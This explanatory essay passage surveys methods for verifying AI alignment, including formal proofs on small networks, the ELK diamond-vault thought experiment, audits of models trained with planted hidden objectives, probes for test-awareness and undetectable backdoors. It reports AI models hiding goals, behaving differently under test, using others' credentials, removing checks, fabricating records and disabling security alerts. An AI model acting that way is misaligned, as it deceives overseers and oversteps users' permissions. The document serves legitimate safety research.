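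Agreement on every input so far does not guarantee agreement on every possible input. A program that recognises multiples of 3 by dividing and one that adds up the digits work differently inside, but they give the same answer for every number. New conditions can affect a frozen program only through its input. The levels on which the CoinRun agent ignored the coin were inputs that training had left out, so such cases are no evidence about systems that agree on every possible input.

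The claim can be true of systems whose weights can still change, because further training may push two networks in different directions if they compute the same function with different weights. It can also be true if "every input" leaves out something the system responds to, such as the date. But the March version had a deeper problem, which is that two of its assumptions were inconsistent. One made alignment depend only on the function a system computes, as Rice's theorem requires, while the other allowed two systems with the same function to differ in alignment. A developer may reasonably care about a system's goals as well as its behaviour, but then she can't use Rice's theorem to show that nobody can verify those goals. The May version assumes only that systems can agree on any finite set of inputs and still differ in alignment, which is much easier to defend.

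### Networks small enough for a proof

Agarwal also reports an experiment with a real but tiny network, which passes two numbers through 32 units to a single output. Agarwal trained it to give at least 0.5 whenever both numbers lie between 0.5 and 1, then tried to prove that it always does.

The method, *interval bound propagation*, follows ranges through the network instead of single numbers. If one unit's value lies between 1 and 2 and another's between 3 and 5, their sum must lie between 4 and 7, and so on up to the output. The method never certifies a network wrongly, but the ranges can become much too wide. For example, if x lies between 0.5 and 1, the method puts x − x between −0.5 and 0.5, because it doesn't track that both are the same x. In Agarwal's experiment, it certified smaller squares covering up to 49 per cent of the region. For the whole region, it could prove only that the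 output is at least 0.0002.

This mainly shows how loose the method is, though Agarwal takes it as confirmation of the trilemma. A network this small can be checked exactly. Each of the 32 units is switched off on one side of a straight line across the region, and 32 lines cut a plane into at most 529 pieces. Within each piece, the output rises or falls evenly, so its lowest value is at a corner. Computing the output at every corner therefore shows whether the network keeps to its rule at all of the infinitely many points in the region. The number of pieces grows enormously with more inputs and layers, so nobody can do the same for a language model.

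Understanding how a network works can shorten a proof of its accuracy. Jason Gross and colleagues tested this in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (2024), using small transformers, the type of network behind language models, trained to pick the largest number from a short list. Running such a network on every possible list proves how accurate it is. Gross and colleagues wrote 102 computer-assisted proof strategies, many of which replace part of that work with an account of what the weights do, and applied them to 151 networks. Shorter proofs seemed to require more understanding of how the network works, and more faithful accounts gave tighter guarantees of accuracy.

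The difficulty was that a proof has to allow for the worst that the unexplained part of each weight matrix could do, and these allowances build up from step to step. An account that describes a network well enough for most purposes may therefore still give a weak guarantee. These proofs also had a target that was easy to define, the largest number in a list.

### A reporter for what the model knows

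*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021) shows that when nobody can write the target down, asking the model instead leads back to the same problem, even if the developer has complete access to the model's internal workings.

"Eliciting Latent Knowledge" describes an imagined AI system that guards a diamond in a vault. One part of it, the predictor, predicts what the vault's camera will show after any sequence of actions. The system then picks actions whose predicted video looks good to people. Some sequences are too complicated for people to follow, and some of those might replace the diamond with a fake or tamper with the camera. The predictor must account for the tampering in some form to predict the video correctly.

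The developers therefore add a *reporter*, which uses the predictor's internal calculations to answer questions such as "Is the diamond still in the room?" They train it on cases that people can judge with confidence. Two reporters fit all these cases. The *direct translator* finds the answer in the predictor's calculations and translates it into terms people understand. The *human simulator* predicts what a person would believe after watching the video.

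| What happens | What the camera shows | Direct translator: still there? | Human simulator: still there? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody touches the diamond | The diamond | Yes | Yes |
| A thief takes it openly | An empty stand | No | No |
| A thief takes it and clumsily sticks a photograph over the lens | An obvious photograph | No | No |
| A thief swaps it for a perfect fake | What looks like the diamond | No | Yes |

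Only the last case separates the two reporters, and people would label it incorrectly. If the training data includes such a case with the wrong label, the human simulator scores better on it. Without such mistakes, both reporters have the same score, and Christiano and colleagues say it isn't obvious which one training would find.

The next strategy is to improve the training data. One person operates the vault and tries to fool the observers, and the reporter trains on the operator's labels. The camera's software might have a hundred weaknesses, and the operator might exploit one that an observer hasn't thought of. The observer will see nothing wrong, so a reporter that imitates the observer now gets the answer wrong in training.

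But this removes only one of the bad reporters. Another could imitate an observer who checks all hundred weaknesses. It would fit the operator's labels equally well but still fail on tampering that no person could recognise. Christiano and colleagues conclude that better data of this kind isn't enough, and that the training method also needs an inductive bias towards the direct translator. They were looking for a method that works in the worst case, so their counterexamples show that a method could fail, not that it probably would.

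### Auditors looking for a planted goal

Researchers can test how well people detect a hidden goal by deliberately training a model to have one. Samuel Marks and colleagues at Anthropic did this in *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives* (2025). They first trained a language model on invented documents describing flaws in the programs that score AI answers during training, such as giving higher scores to recipes that contain chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit some of these flaws. It also exploited others that this second stage had never rewarded, which suggests that it had learned the general goal of getting high scores from these programs and not just a list of habits.

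Four teams who didn't know any of this then investigated the model. Three had access to its weights and training data, and all three found the hidden goal. The fourth could only send the model questions and read its answers, and did not find it. The successful teams used several methods, including searches of the training data and *sparse autoencoders*, which break a network's internal activity into many simpler features that people can try to label.

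The result can't show which kind of access made the difference, because there were only four teams and those given the weights were also given the training data. The fourth team's failure also doesn't prove that the model's answers couldn't have revealed the goal. When Marks and colleagues later compared methods, they found that the model hid its goal when it wrote as an assistant but could reveal it when it had to write the user's side of a conversation.

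Later in 2025, Anthropic reported that it had an AI agent investigate the same model without access to the training data. The agent found the hidden goal in 13 per cent of single investigations. Combining the findings of many investigations raised the success rate to 42 per cent.

*AuditBench* (Abhay Sheshadri and colleagues, 2026) provides a larger collection of 56 models, each with one of 14 planted behaviours that it doesn't reveal when asked. Tools for looking inside a model sometimes helped the investigating agent, but it did best with tools that need only the model's answers, such as having other models write many varied questions. Models that had learned their behaviour from invented documents were much easier to audit than those that had learned it from demonstrations. An auditor's record with one set of planted goals may therefore not carry over to another.

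Companies also audit models in which nobody has planted anything. Infobae reports that OpenAI's auditing agents, which have a lot of computing power to search for failures, found models that had used other people's credentials to finish a task, removed checks that were in the way, or fabricated records without telling the user. In another case that OpenAI disclosed, a user told an agent not to send messages on Slack, a workplace chat service. The agent took this to cover automatic security alerts as well, and switched them off. The instruction could apply to only the agent's own messages or to automatic alerts too, and the agent picked the second reading, which the user almost certainly hadn't thought of. Such audits can show that a model fails, but when they find nothing, nobody knows how many problems they have missed.

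### Checking the reading

An auditor who looks inside a model also has to infer a concept from examples when she interprets what she finds. Suppose she trains a probe to detect when a model treats a conversation as a test. She uses the model's internal activity during 500 tests and 500 ordinary conversations, and the probe sorts new conversations correctly. It might be detecting the model's estimate that it is in a test or, if the tests happened to be more formal, the model's response to formal language. Santos-Grueiro points out that researchers still can't establish whether an internal feature reflects robust alignment or a superficial rule.

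Changing a model's internal activity and observing its behaviour is a stronger check on a probe than using the probe to sort records. *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* describes a 2025 experiment in which Hua and colleagues trained a model to behave differently when it recognised a test. By adjusting its internal activity, they made it behave during a test as it did with real users. This would probably not have worked if the probe had picked up only formal language. But they tried the adjustment on a finite number of cases, and they could tell it had worked because they had trained the model and knew how it behaved with users.

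Inspecting a model's internals is still useful, because models that give the same answers can have different mechanisms. For example, a network that classifies black-and-white pictures could have one extra unit that reverses its answer on a single picture. Testing would almost never find that picture, but anyone who looks at the unit's weights can draw it and confirm it with one test.

This also affects Arvan's argument that no amount of evidence could justify trusting a model. Suppose again that there is a 60 per cent probability that a model has learned a function that lies only after some event absent from testing, and a 40 per cent probability that it has learned one that is always truthful. Passed tests can't change these probabilities, but a model that lies only after the event must contain something that detects the event. Suppose an auditor's method finds such mechanisms 90 per cent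 of the time and never raises a false alarm. If it finds nothing in this model, the probability that the model has learned the lying function falls to 13 per cent.

Someone who wants to hide a mechanism in an AI system may be able to defeat any method of testing or inspecting it. In *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (2022), Shafi Goldwasser and colleagues proved that, for certain simple types of network and under standard cryptographic assumptions, a dishonest trainer can add a secret trigger that no efficient method can detect, even with full access to the weights. The result applies to deliberate sabotage, not to goals that arise by accident in ordinary training.

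For accidental goals, the 90 per cent detection rate is the weak point in the calculation. An auditor can measure it only on models where she already knows the answer, usually models with planted goals, and *AuditBench* found that the success rate depends on how the goals are planted. If her method would find only 20 per cent of the mechanisms that arise without planting, a clean result lowers the probability from 60 per cent to 55 per cent.
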